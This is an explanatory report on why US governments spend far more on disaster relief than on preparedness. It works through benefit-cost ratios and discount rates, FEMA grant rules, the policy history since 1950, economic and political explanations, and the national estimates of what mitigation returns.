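# Why governments underinvest in disaster preparedness despite high measured returns

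## What counts as preparedness and how its return is calculated

Disaster preparedness spending is what governments spend before a flood, storm, earthquake or wildfire to reduce the harm it does. Relief spending comes afterwards and pays for aid, repair and rebuilding. Most studies of preparedness report that it avoids more harm than it costs, often several times more, yet governments spend far more on relief. In 2026, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) agreed to help Oregon rebuild public works damaged by storms the previous December, but refused the state mitigation money, which would have gone towards reducing the damage from later storms. FEMA gave no reason, according to the Oregon Department of Emergency Management's *Oregon Appeals FEMA's Denial of Hazard Mitigation Grant Program*, although FEMA puts the saving from mitigation at up to six dollars for each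 dollar spent. By March 2026, President Trump had gone a year without approving any state's or tribe's request for mitigation money, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026), while FEMA's acting leader was still telling the public that mitigation lowers the cost of future disasters.

Political scientists have argued since 2009 that governments underinvest in disaster preparedness because voters reward relief but not preparedness. But a high reported return does not by itself prove that a government spends too little. Understanding why requires defining preparedness and working through how its return is calculated.

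### Mitigation, other preparedness and relief

Mitigation is the part of preparedness that reduces damage over the long term. Standard examples are raising a house so that floodwater can pass underneath and buying a flood-prone house to demolish it. Protecting houses one at a time is expensive. FEMA's *Over $137 Million in Federal Funding Announced* lists $825,000 for three family homes in one Florida county.

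Other preparedness changes what people can do in a flood without making buildings less exposed. *FEMA Approves Disaster Funding* (Tulsa Today, 2026) lists a batch of FEMA awards from September 2026 that included more than $478,000 to the village of Ruidoso, New Mexico, for a high-water warning and alert system. The same batch included more than $1 million to West Monroe, Louisiana, for clearing debris after a winter storm, which is clearly relief rather than preparedness.

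Any split of a disaster budget into "before" and "after" is approximate. FEMA pays for warning systems through its Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, so it counts them as mitigation in its accounts. It describes that programme as post-disaster funding because the money usually follows a disaster declaration, but this report counts the projects as preparedness because they guard against the next disaster. Public Assistance, FEMA's main programme for repairing public property, can also pay for some mitigation. In the September 2026 batch of awards, FEMA put $160.4 million under Public Assistance and $2.3 million under hazard mitigation, but the mitigation projects it gave as examples add up to about $5 million. On either figure, the Public Assistance total was more than thirty times larger, though one batch of awards is a poor guide to a whole year's budget.

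### The benefit-cost ratio

A benefit-cost ratio is the present value of the harm that analysts expect a measure to avoid, divided by the present value of its cost. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal. The following hypothetical example shows the quantities involved.

A house near a river would cost $80,000 to raise. It has a 4% chance of flooding each year, and a flood does $120,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $4,800 a year. This is an average. The owner loses nothing in most years and $120,000 in a bad one, but over 50 years she should expect about two floods, and the chance of at least one is 87%. Raising the house avoids 90% of the damage, so the expected saving is $4,320 a year. If the work lasts 50 years, the expected savings come to $216,000, or 2.7 times the cost. In a real analysis, analysts calculate the expected savings separately for small, medium and extreme floods and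 add up the results.

That total is too generous, because it treats a dollar saved in the fiftieth year as equal to a dollar spent today. Analysts correct for this by discounting: they divide the saving in year *t* by (1 + *r*) multiplied by itself *t* times, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, the $4,320 that the owner expects to save in year 30 is worth about $1,780 now. At 7% it is worth about $570. Adding up all the years gives a compact formula:

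ratio = (*p* × *D* × *a* ÷ *C*) × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)] ÷ *r*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of the flood, *D* the damage it does, *a* the share of damage avoided, *C* the cost of the work and *T* its years of service. For the invented house the results are these:

| Discount rate | Present value of 50 years of savings | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $216,000 | 2.70 |
| 3% | about $111,200 | 1.39 |
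| 7% | about $59,600 | 0.75 |

The same project is therefore a good investment at a 3% discount rate and a bad one at 7%, with break-even at about 4.9%. Mitigation is unusually sensitive to the discount rate because the whole cost falls at the start and the benefits arrive over decades. The flood probability matters even more. If the chance were 1% a year, the conventional "100-year flood", the benefit-cost ratio would drop to 0.35 at the 3% rate, and the benefits would not cover the cost at any plausible discount rate.

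What analysts include in *D* depends on convention as well as measurement. The federal rules, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), direct agencies to count benefits to society as a whole, whoever receives them, and to leave out pure transfers, where one person's gain is another's payment. A relief cheque is a transfer. The benefit of raising a house is the damage it prevents, whether the owner, an insurer or the taxpayer would have paid for it, so a ratio above 1 does not mean that the Treasury gets its money back. The circular also limits the count to incremental benefits, which means that a grant to raise a house has no safety benefit if the owner would have raised it anyway.

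Published analyses tend to count a narrow range of benefits and harms. Akhter, Bastola and colleagues (2025), in *A review of flood mitigation benefit-cost analyses’ inclusiveness of environmental watershed effects*, examined 29 academic analyses of flood projects and found that most priced property damage, that environmental effects often went unpriced, and that almost none covered who gained. Omitting benefits biases the benefit-cost ratio downwards, while omitting harms, such as a flood wall sending water on to a neighbour downstream, biases it upwards. Measuring benefits by property value also favours places with expensive homes. In the review's example, such an analysis could favour protecting 25 homes worth $1 million each over 75 homes worth $250,000 each, although protecting the second group would benefit three times as many people.

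### FEMA's pass mark and the 7% rate

The Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid, requires the mitigation that FEMA funds to be cost-effective. FEMA interprets this as a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1, and according to its guidance page for applicants, *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, it never waives the requirement. In June 2026, the requirement still applied to construction projects under FEMA's *FY 26 Pre-Disaster Mitigation (PDM) Congressionally Directed Spending (CDS) Grant Program* (2026), which offered $189.7 million for 125 projects that Congress had already chosen by name.

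As of 2026, FEMA requires a discount rate of 7%, which OMB set in 1992. OMB revised its circular in November 2023, so FEMA's *Update to the Discount Rate Used in Benefit-Cost Analysis of Hazard Mitigation* (2024) lowered the rate to 3.1%. On 8 April 2025, OMB revoked the revision and reinstated the 1992 text. The Association of State Floodplain Managers told its members in *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* that any mitigation project FEMA had not awarded by that day had to use 7%. The invented house would have passed on 7 April with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.36 but failed the next day with a ratio of 0.75.

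The rate does not appear to have changed since then. In April 2026, consultants briefing applicants still gave it as 7% in Tidal Basin Group's *Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA) Updates* (2026). It is easy to confuse this rate with a lower set of federal rates. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, a memo by OMB's director (Vought, 2026), put the real 30-year rate at 2.0%, but that rate applies to leases and comparisons of cost alone, and the memo expressly excludes benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

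The argument for 7% is that if a levee earns less than private investment would, the country might have done better to leave the money with businesses. OMB chose the figure as an approximation of the average pre-tax return on private investment at the time. But OMB acknowledges in its circular that public projects displace consumption as well as private investment, and the return on capital is a poor measure of what people lose when they put off consuming. The estimate also dates from 1992. The 7% rate has never applied to all federal projects, because a 1974 law sets a separate planning rate for federal water projects, based on Treasury yields (Congressional Research Service, 2016). That rate is 3.25% for the year to September 2026, according to PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026), a summary of the official notice. A levee planned by the Army Corps of Engineers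 and a drainage scheme funded by FEMA can therefore be evaluated at very different discount rates, even if they are on the same river.

*The Cost of Cost-Effectiveness* (Miller, Clancy and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study commissioned by FEMA, concluded that nobody can determine the ideal discount rate and that the practical approach is to show results at several rates. That seems right for borderline projects. The choice of rate hardly matters for very good ones, since a 50-year project with a benefit-cost ratio of 6 at 3% still has a ratio of about 3.2 at 7%.

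Many applicants never do the full calculation. For common types of project, they can use benefits that FEMA has already calculated instead of analysing the individual building. In 2013 FEMA reviewed about 11,000 projects and found average benefits of $175,000 for raising a building and $276,000 for buying one out. FEMA's *Cost Effectiveness Determinations for Acquisitions and Elevations in Special Flood Hazard Areas* (2013) therefore treated any such project in the mapped 100-year floodplain as cost-effective if it cost no more than the average benefit. FEMA has since updated the values, most recently to build in the 7% rate. By the 2013 figures the invented house, at $80,000, would pass comfortably, even though its own analysis at 7% gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.75. For projects under $1 million, applicants can now also submit a narrative from which FEMA estimates the ratio, according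 to ASFPM's *FEMA Releases Application Support Material for HMA Projects Under $1 Million*. These short cuts are sensible because the cost of a full analysis can be enough to stop a small project, but they make a pass weaker evidence that the work on a particular house is worth its cost.

### Average and marginal return

Underinvestment means leaving unfunded projects whose expected benefits exceed their costs. Whether a government underinvests therefore depends on the marginal return, which is the return on the next project it would fund. Most published figures are averages over projects that already have their money, and an average can be high while the next project is worthless. Suppose that a state has five possible projects, again invented, each costing $10 million, with these benefit-cost ratios:

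1. buying out the street that floods most often: 11
2. replacing an undersized culvert: 5
3. strengthening a hospital roof: 2
4. raising a row of houses: 0.9
5. building a levee around farmland: 0.4

If the state funds the first three projects, its programme has an average ratio of 6. It should stop there, because the fourth project would cost more than it saves, so the high average does not justify a bigger budget. If the state funds only the first two, the average rises to 8, but the state is underinvesting because the hospital roof would return twice its cost.

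FEMA does not rank projects by their benefit-cost ratios. When Miller and colleagues studied the process, a project needed a ratio of at least 1, but a higher ratio earned no advantage. FEMA ranked qualifying projects on points for other things, such as the strength of the community's building codes. Applicants therefore had little reason to keep documenting benefits once they passed 1, and they tended to submit ratios just above it. For its 2026 grants, FEMA plans to track the combined ratio of all the projects it funds, which is again an average.

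Excess demand for grants is better evidence about the return on additional spending. RAND researchers found that in the 2021 fiscal year, applications were four times the available money in FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme and three times in its Flood Mitigation Assistance programme. Nearly every project had to show a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1 to be eligible, and the standard discount rate at the time was 7%, which lowers the measured value of long-lived projects. Many worthwhile projects therefore probably went unfunded. Their returns are much less clear, because FEMA would have rejected some of the applications on review, and the applicants, who wanted the grants, supplied the numbers. A project with a reported ratio of 1.1 may have a true ratio of 3 if its sponsors stopped counting benefits early, or 0.8 if they overestimated the flood risk. The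 excess demand suggests some underinvestment, but it doesn't support the claim that the next dollar would return six.

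## 1950 to 2004: How relief outgrew preparedness in the United States

For most of its history the United States had no general programme of disaster relief. Between 1803 and 1947 the federal government gave aid after natural disasters at least 128 times, each time for a single event, according to *The Disaster Relief Fund* (Painter, 2022), a history from the Congressional Research Service. Some presidents opposed even this. In 1887 Grover Cleveland vetoed $10,000 of seed for Texas farmers after a drought, partly because he believed federal aid would teach people to expect more of it.

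### From the 1950 act to the Stafford Act

The Disaster Relief Act of 1950 made federal relief a permanent programme. If a governor asked for help and the president declared a major disaster, federal money could pay for emergency aid and for repairs to local public facilities. Congress limited the total to $5 million, but the first supplemental appropriation under the act provided $25 million and waived the limit.

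The relief programme then grew in response to particular disasters. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964, the western floods that followed and Hurricane Betsy in 1965, Congress passed special laws that gave the affected states more generous aid, and it later offered similar aid to every state. By 1970, the year after Hurricane Camille, the federal programme covered temporary housing and the permanent repair of state and local facilities. Preparedness gained much less. The 1969 act offered states matching funds to write preparedness plans, and the 1974 act strengthened that effort. The Army Corps of Engineers built levees under separate flood-control laws.

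In 1988 Congress amended the 1974 act and renamed it the Stafford Act. The federal government would pay at least 75% of the cost of emergency response, debris removal and repairs to public facilities. The same amendments created the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, which paid half the cost of projects to reduce later damage. Congress raised that share to 75% in 1993, after that year's Mississippi floods.

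The federal government capped these post-disaster grants at a share of the relief a state received. The cap was at first 10% of federal spending on repairs to public property, and from 1993 it was 15% of most federal disaster aid. Mitigation money therefore rose and fell with relief but could never match it, and a state that went ten years without a disaster received no grants in that time.

### Project Impact and the Disaster Mitigation Act

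James Lee Witt, FEMA's director under President Clinton, started Project Impact in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. It gave them seed money, typically a few hundred thousand dollars and at most about $1 million, to survey their hazards, recruit local businesses as partners and begin work such as securing houses and schools against earthquakes. The programme grew from seven pilot communities to nearly 250, but its budget was only about $25 million a year, or nine cents per American. On 28 February 2001, the Bush administration proposed ending it on the grounds that it had not proved effective. An earthquake struck Seattle, one of the pilot communities, the same day, and the city's mayor credited Project Impact with limiting the damage, though one moderate earthquake was too little evidence to show whether he was right. Congress did not renew the programme's funding.

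By then Congress had passed a more permanent replacement, the Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000. It authorised grants for mitigation before disasters, with the federal government normally paying 75% of the cost. It also required states and local governments to write mitigation plans to qualify for certain kinds of aid, and offered more post-disaster mitigation money to states with especially thorough plans. Congress appropriated $25 million for the new grants in fiscal 2002 and about $150 million in 2003. But in 2003 it cut the standard ceiling on post-disaster mitigation grants from 15% of disaster aid to 7.5%, so it was partly moving money from one kind of mitigation to another.

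### The spending record

Healy and Malhotra (2009) made the best-known measurement of the balance between relief and preparedness in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a study known more for its finding that voters reward relief but not preparedness. They used a Census Bureau record of federal spending in every county and classified each programme by its official description. They counted grants to repair public buildings and payments for lost crops as relief, and flood control, hazard mitigation grants, emergency planning and firefighter training as preparedness.

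From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1. The table gives the figures for the three fiscal years before each presidential election, in January 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief per head | Damage per head | Relief per dollar of damage | Preparedness per head (without firefighting grants) | Preparedness per dollar of relief (without firefighting grants) |
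|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $45.24 | $0.11 | $1.41 ($1.41) | $0.28 ($0.28) |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $113.54 | $0.06 | $1.02 ($1.00) | $0.14 ($0.14) |
| 1996 | $37.42 | about $231 | $0.16 | $1.22 ($1.11) | $0.03 ($0.03) |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $166.82 | $0.21 | $1.75 ($1.59) | $0.05 ($0.05) |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $116.30 | $0.59 | $3.55 ($0.53) | $0.05 ($0.01) |

(For 1996 the published table has damage of $23.98 per head. This must be a misprint, because the authors' own total for those years, $61.8 billion, comes to roughly ten times as much.)

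The firefighting grants make a large difference in 2004 because Congress expanded them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mostly with terrorism in mind. Excluding these grants, spending on preparedness for natural disasters hardly changed up to the 2000 period, then fell by two thirds by the 2004 period. The ratio fell sharply mainly because relief grew. Relief grew because damage per head was 2.6 times higher in the 2004 period than in the 1988 period, and the federal government paid 5.3 times as much for each dollar of damage.

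These figures probably overstate the change. The 1980s were an unusually quiet decade for disasters, so the series starts from a low point. The 2004 figure may also be too high, because Healy and Malhotra sorted spending by programme and not by the cause of the disaster. Painter records that Congress put $8.04 billion into FEMA's relief fund specifically for the September 11 attacks, or about $33 a head in 2008 dollars. If the 2004 figure includes most of that money, relief for natural disasters was closer to $35 a head, about the same as in the two previous periods. It would then have risen sevenfold since 1988 instead of nearly fourteenfold, with almost all of the rise coming before 1996.

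Preparedness spending is also hard to count. The Army Corps spent far more on flood control in this period than the $195 million a year counted as preparedness, so much of its direct work on levees and dams seems to be missing from the total. Neither Project Impact nor the grants under the 2000 act are named in the list of programmes. Even if every dollar Congress appropriated for those grants up to 2004 were added, preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants, would still be below three cents per dollar of relief in the last period. The relief total leaves out $1.81 billion a year in disaster loans. The 16-to-1 ratio is therefore rough, but the gap between relief and FEMA's preparedness grants clearly widened after 1992.

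FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came from criticism of the government, mainly for failing to help victims quickly after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. That is plausible, but it explains why relief rose better than why preparedness stayed so low. Preparedness may have stayed low for several other reasons, even if voters did not dislike it.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

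The economist James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma in a 1975 essay of that name. A donor would like a recipient to help himself but will assist him either way. The recipient knows this, so he makes less effort.

Suppose a town faces a flood that will do $12 million of damage. A levee would cost the town $5 million and cut the damage to $4 million, so it is worth building. Federal relief, if it comes, covers 75% of the damage. Suppose the federal government, out of compassion or fear of bad press, regards each dollar of uncovered damage as twice as bad as a dollar of its own spending. The table shows each side's losses under each outcome, in millions of dollars, so lower numbers are better.

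| | Federal government pays relief | Federal government refuses relief |
|---|---|---|
| **Town builds the levee** | Town 6, federal 5 | Town 9, federal 8 |
| **Town does not build** | Town 3, federal 15 | Town 12, federal 24 |

The federal government does better by paying relief whatever the town has done. The town can predict this, so it compares 6 with 3 and does not build. The flood then does $12 million of damage, whereas the levee and the remaining damage would have cost $9 million together. If the town believed that the federal government would refuse relief, it would build, and the federal cost would fall from 15 to 8. But the town has no reason to believe this, because once the flood has happened, the federal government does worse by refusing.

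Some evidence counts against this account, at least for households. When the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed homeowners in hazardous areas in the 1970s, most did not expect federal aid after a disaster, so the prospect of aid could not have led them to neglect their defences. Town governments are more likely to know the rules, so the account may fit them better. It would fail for towns too if those with long experience of generous relief spent as much of their own money on protection as similar towns without that experience.

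The dilemma also does not explain the federal government's own behaviour, because a government that knows it will pay for the damage has an unusually strong reason to pay for prevention. In the example, if the federal government offered to pay 75% of the cost of the levee, the town's total cost would fall to 2.25, so the town would build it, and the federal cost would be 8.75 instead of 15.

### Moral hazard between federal and local government

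Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. It can arise even when the government makes no empty threat to withhold aid. The Stafford Act promises in advance that the federal government will pay 75% of the cost of public repairs once the president declares a disaster, so a mayor can plan around that money. Local governments also decide what people may build on a flood plain and collect property tax on those buildings, while federal taxpayers bear much of the cost when it floods.

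The size of the distortion depends on how the federal government shares both costs. If a project has a benefit-cost ratio of *R* for the country, the federal government pays a share *s* of the damage and a share *m* of the project, then the ratio from the town's point of view is:

town's ratio = *R* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

With 75% relief and no grant for mitigation, the town gets only a quarter of the benefit and pays the whole cost, so a project must return four dollars per dollar before it is worthwhile locally. Under the 1988 rules, with a 50% mitigation grant, it had to return two. Since 1993 the two shares have usually both been 75%, and the distortion disappears for any project that wins a grant. (The formula treats all the damage as public property. Federal aid covers less of private losses, so for those the town's incentive to prepare is stronger.)

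Moral hazard is most convincing as an explanation for why towns neglect work that no grant covers, such as refusing planning permission or enforcing building codes. It is a weak explanation for the shortage of grant-funded projects, because towns apply for far more mitigation money than FEMA has to give, which they would not do if they had stopped caring about damage. Changes in the law would allow a stricter test. If towns kept spending as much of their own money on protection after the 1988 act raised the federal share of their repairs, moral hazard could not have been important.

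### Low take-up of insurance

Insurance could in principle replace some relief and also encourage mitigation, because an insurer can charge less for a raised house. But Healy and Malhotra cite research that found only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997, and the share was not growing. They also cite Kunreuther's finding that government relief often makes up for insufficient cover. Kunreuther argues that take-up is low because many people treat a small yearly probability as zero. They buy a policy after a flood and drop it a few years later, when it seems to have been a waste of money.

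Owners without insurance get no premium discount for protecting their homes, and after a flood they can seek compensation only from the government. This creates demand for relief even if nobody planned to rely on it. The explanation would be much weaker if relief per dollar of damage were just as high where most people had insurance, or if insured owners did no more to protect their homes than uninsured owners.

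Household insurance can account for only part of the gap. Painter reports that between fiscal 2010 and 2019, 55% of the commitments from FEMA's main relief fund went to Public Assistance, which mostly repairs public property, and 15% went to individuals. Even if every household had been insured, most of the bill for roads, schools and water systems would have remained.

### Budget rules that exempt emergencies

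Budget rules help explain why Congress itself funded so little preparedness. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, but exempted anything that Congress and the president designated as an emergency. Congress first used the exemption for disaster relief in fiscal 1992. It could now fund hurricane relief without cutting other spending, whereas money for a programme such as Project Impact, funded through regular appropriations, had to come from something else under the cap.

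For several years from fiscal 1993, Congress also had to designate as an emergency any disaster aid above $320 million or the president's initial request, whichever was lower. A low request therefore moved more of the eventual cost outside the cap. In the 1990s, presidents of both parties asked for less than the government eventually spent. Painter cites a Congressional Budget Office report in which some observers explained this as a way to stay under the caps.

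Avoided losses count for little in this system. FEMA's yearly request for its relief fund leaves out new disasters that would cost the fund more than $500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026). Congress pays for those later through supplemental appropriations. A project that prevents such a disaster therefore doesn't lower the request, even though the project's own cost is counted in full. The planning period is also short. The budget resolution text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published for fiscal 2027 covers ten years, while a levee may last fifty.

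The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Calculation and Use of the Disaster Relief Allowable Adjustment* (2023), from the Congressional Research Service, found little sign that any budget control had significantly restrained American disaster relief since the Second World War. This fits the claim that relief escaped the caps, but it also suggests that relief would have grown without a formal exemption. The record of preparedness spending is stronger evidence against the explanation. If the caps had squeezed this spending, it should have fallen after 1990 and recovered when they expired in 2002. Excluding firefighting grants, it was slightly higher per head before the 2000 election than before the 1988 election, and lower before the 2004 election, though the demands of counter-terrorism complicate the 2004 comparison. The caps may have stopped preparedness spending from growing, but they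 did not noticeably reduce it.

The original caps had ended long before 2026, but relief still had special treatment. The Budget Control Act of 2011 introduced new caps and a separate adjustment for disaster relief, limited by a formula based on past spending. Spending above the limit could still qualify as emergency spending. Those caps ended after fiscal 2021, but later budget resolutions kept the adjustment as a congressional rule. A 2023 law set caps again, but only for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Congress's internal rules also still exempt emergencies, and the fiscal 2026 budget resolution that the Senate passed includes a section on emergency requirements in the House.

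Relief also takes priority when money runs short. FEMA can restrict its main fund to "immediate needs", continuing urgent aid but postponing mitigation and long-term rebuilding. It did so every year from 2003 to 2006 and again in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 pause pushed about $8 billion of projects into the next fiscal year. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced new restrictions during a lapse in appropriations, although the fund still held roughly $9.3 billion, far more than at the start of earlier pauses, according to the Congressional Research Service. These projects are delayed rather than cancelled, but a town waiting to raise its houses remains exposed in the meantime.

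### Relief as a political resource

Relief may also have grown because politicians can direct it to places that matter to them. Witt told the Senate in 1996 that disasters "are very political events". The Stafford Act gives the president no precise criteria for declaring a disaster and forbids using an arithmetic formula to decide how much aid a place receives. After the 1988 amendments loosened the definition of a disaster, declarations rose from an average of 25 a year in 1983–1988 to 41 in 1989–1994.

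*The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (Garrett and Sobel 2002, published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2003) tested for political influence at both stages, using all 50 states from 1991 to 1999. For declarations, Garrett and Sobel measured how much each state mattered to a president seeking re-election by multiplying its electoral votes by a weight, which was 1 if the two parties had won the state equally often since 1956 and 0 if one party had always won it. A state with 20 electoral votes scored 20 if it was evenly split, 15 if one party had won a quarter of the time, and 0 if one party had always won. They also controlled for the number of disasters that insurers had recorded in the state.

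States that scored higher on importance received more disaster declarations. An extra 20 points added an estimated 0.34 declarations a year, compared with an average of 1.5. States also received about one more declaration each in 1996, when Clinton was running for re-election, than in 1991. States did not receive more declarations when their governor, or more of their congressional delegation, belonged to the president's party.

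In their analysis of payments, Garrett and Sobel controlled for insurance claims, Red Cross aid and the number of declarations. Each House member on a subcommittee that supervised FEMA's main disaster programmes was associated with an extra $36.6 million a year for the member's state, and each one on a subcommittee for its smaller programmes with an extra $24.7 million. Senators had no detectable effect. Garrett and Sobel multiplied these estimates by the number of House members on the subcommittees and attributed 44.5% of all FEMA disaster payments to political influence. This figure is the source of the often-repeated claim that politics drives nearly half of disaster relief.

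The 44.5% estimate is very uncertain. By the paper's statistics, the $36.6 million could plausibly be anywhere from about $6 million to $67 million. The estimate may partly reflect state size, because large states have more House members on every committee and more public property for FEMA to repair, which private insurance claims do not measure. The calculation also assumes that the money would have gone unspent without those members, but some of it might have gone to other states. A follow-up study, *The Political Economy of FEMA*, covered the years between FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina. It found that politically important states still received more declarations, but states with members on the oversight committees no longer received more money. The finding that politics influences declarations is therefore more reliable than the finding about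 money.

Even that finding concerns where relief goes and does not show why Congress prefers relief to preparedness. A president could steer a mitigation grant to a swing state as easily as a relief payment. If preparedness grants followed political interest as closely as relief does, political targeting could not explain why the government spends more on relief, unless politicians gained more from a dollar of relief than from a dollar of preparedness.

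## 2005 to 2026: The national estimates of what mitigation returns

How much the United States has lost by favouring relief over mitigation depends on what mitigation returns. Congress ordered a study, and the National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS), a federally chartered nonprofit, published the results in 2005. It estimated that each dollar of FEMA mitigation grants between 1993 and 2003 would save Americans about four dollars in future losses. In January 2018 NIBS put the return on federal grants at six dollars for each dollar spent. NIBS wrote in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) that people had used the earlier figure to justify mitigation of every kind, although it covered only work funded by FEMA grants.

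### How the 2005 study reached four to one

The researchers sampled 89 FEMA-funded projects, of which 22 dealt with floods, 42 with wind and 25 with earthquakes. They sampled large projects at a higher rate, so the 89 made up 1.8% of the projects but 13.5% of the money. These details come from *Potential Cost Savings from the Pre-Disaster Mitigation Program* (Beider, 2007), a review for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress independent cost estimates.

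For each project, the researchers estimated future losses with and without the work, mainly using HAZUS-MH, a set of FEMA computer models. For a reinforced school, for example, the models estimate the damage that earthquakes of several strengths would do with and without the reinforcement, and convert it into costs. Analysts then weight the savings by the yearly chance of each earthquake. The researchers assumed the work would last 50 years on most buildings and 100 years on important structures, and they used a discount rate of 2%. They valued harm to the environment and historic buildings by adapting figures from earlier studies.

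The researchers therefore predicted all of these savings rather than waiting for disasters to hit the 89 projects and counting the damage. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of FEMA Hazard Mitigation Grants*, a paper on the study, reports the same overall ratio of about four to one, with variation by hazard and type of mitigation.

Beider made two corrections. First, he discounted deaths and injuries at the same rate as money. The researchers had discounted only money, on the view that a life saved in 40 years is worth as much as one saved today. Under their method, a life-saving project always looks better if the government postpones it, because it saves as many lives at a lower present cost. Second, he replaced the simple average of the projects' ratios with total savings divided by total costs. If a $1 million project returns 9 to 1 and a $9 million project returns 1 to 1, the simple average is 5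 to 1, but the two projects together return only 1.8 to 1.

The table shows the original ratios, Beider's corrected ones, and his approximate conversion to the 7% discount rate that FEMA required applicants to use. The last column gives the ratios that applicants for FEMA's newer Pre-Disaster Mitigation grants calculated for their own projects, also at 7%.

| Hazard | 2005 study | Corrected, 2% | Corrected, 7% | Applicants' figures, 7% |
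|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 5.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Wind | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Earthquake | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

The two sets of estimates agree well on flood and wind, but for earthquakes the applicants' ratio is more than ten times higher. Beider thought the true earthquake ratio lay between 0.9 and 5.0, a wide range for a type of project that took over a third of the new programme's money. The 25 sampled earthquake projects may have been unusually poor, since two of them had very small estimated effects. FEMA staff also warned him that the earthquake models in the applicants' software might change substantially.

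### Savings to society and to the federal budget

Congress had asked CBO whether mitigation before disasters would reduce federal spending after them, a narrower question than whether it benefits society. Beider examined 317 projects that the Pre-Disaster Mitigation programme had funded since 2004, which cost $494 million, including $310 million from the federal government. He estimated that they would prevent $1.6 billion in losses, or about three dollars for each dollar spent by all levels of government. Using his ratios for flood, wind and earthquake projects at a 7% discount rate, the return on the whole programme falls to about $1.60 per dollar.

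To find the savings to the federal budget, Beider first estimated that the projects would prevent about $1.2 billion of property damage. Federal disaster spending had historically equalled between 34% and 45% of such damage. If spending fell in proportion to the damage, the government would save between $400 million and $540 million, or $1.30 to $1.70 for each federal dollar invested. The projects could therefore pay for themselves, but he put the saving at only $10 million to $20 million a year. FEMA's disaster aid had averaged $5.3 billion a year in the decade before Hurricane Katrina.

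Both estimates attribute the full effect of the projects to the grants, even for any projects that towns would have paid for without federal help. Beider could not say how many such projects there were. He also cited evidence in the other direction, from case studies of eight communities where federal grants often led to further mitigation work.

His review also adds to the budgetary explanation for low preparedness spending. Most disaster relief depends on later votes in Congress, so the official scorekeepers could not count lower relief as an offset to the cost of a mitigation programme. They could in principle count savings in federal flood insurance, because its spending is mandatory. But in 2007 the insurance programme was so short of money that CBO expected any savings to go towards a backlog of unpaid claims. A member of Congress could therefore have to present a mitigation proposal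 as a net cost even if it would save the Treasury money.

### What the six-to-one figure contains

For the later study, NIBS examined mitigation grants from FEMA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Economic Development Administration. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019), the data covered 23 programmes from 1993 to 2016. The projects cost $27.4 billion, and the researchers expected them to avoid $157.9 billion of losses.

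NIBS changed its method between the two estimates, so the rise from four to six does not mean that mitigation had become more effective. It assumed that buildings would last 75 years instead of 50, which raises the present value of a constant annual saving by about a fifth at the study's discount rate of 2.2%. It also counted several benefits for the first time, including avoided post-traumatic stress and reductions in the overhead and profit that people pay for when they buy insurance.

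The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), a collection of fact sheets on the study, divides the total as follows. (The fact sheet's printed percentages add up to 105, but the dollar amounts add up correctly.)

| Benefit | Billions of dollars | Per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress | 68.1 | 2.49 |
| Property | 58.1 | 2.12 |
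| Living expenses and direct business interruption | 12.9 | 0.47 |
| Insurance costs other than claims | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| Indirect business interruption | 6.3 | 0.23 |
| Lost public services | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| **Total** | **157.9** | **5.76** |

The ratio is about 3.3 without casualties and stress, and about 2.1 for property alone. Lives and injuries belong in the calculation, since protecting people is the main purpose of a tornado shelter. But over two of the "six dollars saved" are the value that analysts place on avoiding suffering, lost earnings and death, though the phrase suggests money that someone will keep.

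The breakdown by hazard shows where those benefits come from.

| Hazard | Cost | Benefit | Ratio | Ratio without casualties and stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | $11.5 billion | $82 billion | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Wind | $13.6 billion | $70 billion | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Earthquake | $2.2 billion | $5.7 billion | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Wildfire | $56 million | $173 million | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The flood estimate rests mainly on property damage. Most of the money went to buying and demolishing houses that were likely to flood, so the public can easily see what it got. Wind projects took half of the total spending and included many safe rooms, which are reinforced shelters. Wind projects account for $62 billion of the $68.1 billion in casualty benefits, and without those benefits they return about 60 cents per dollar. A reader who doubts the estimates of injuries therefore has little reason to accept the case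 for the wind projects but should still accept the case for the flood projects.

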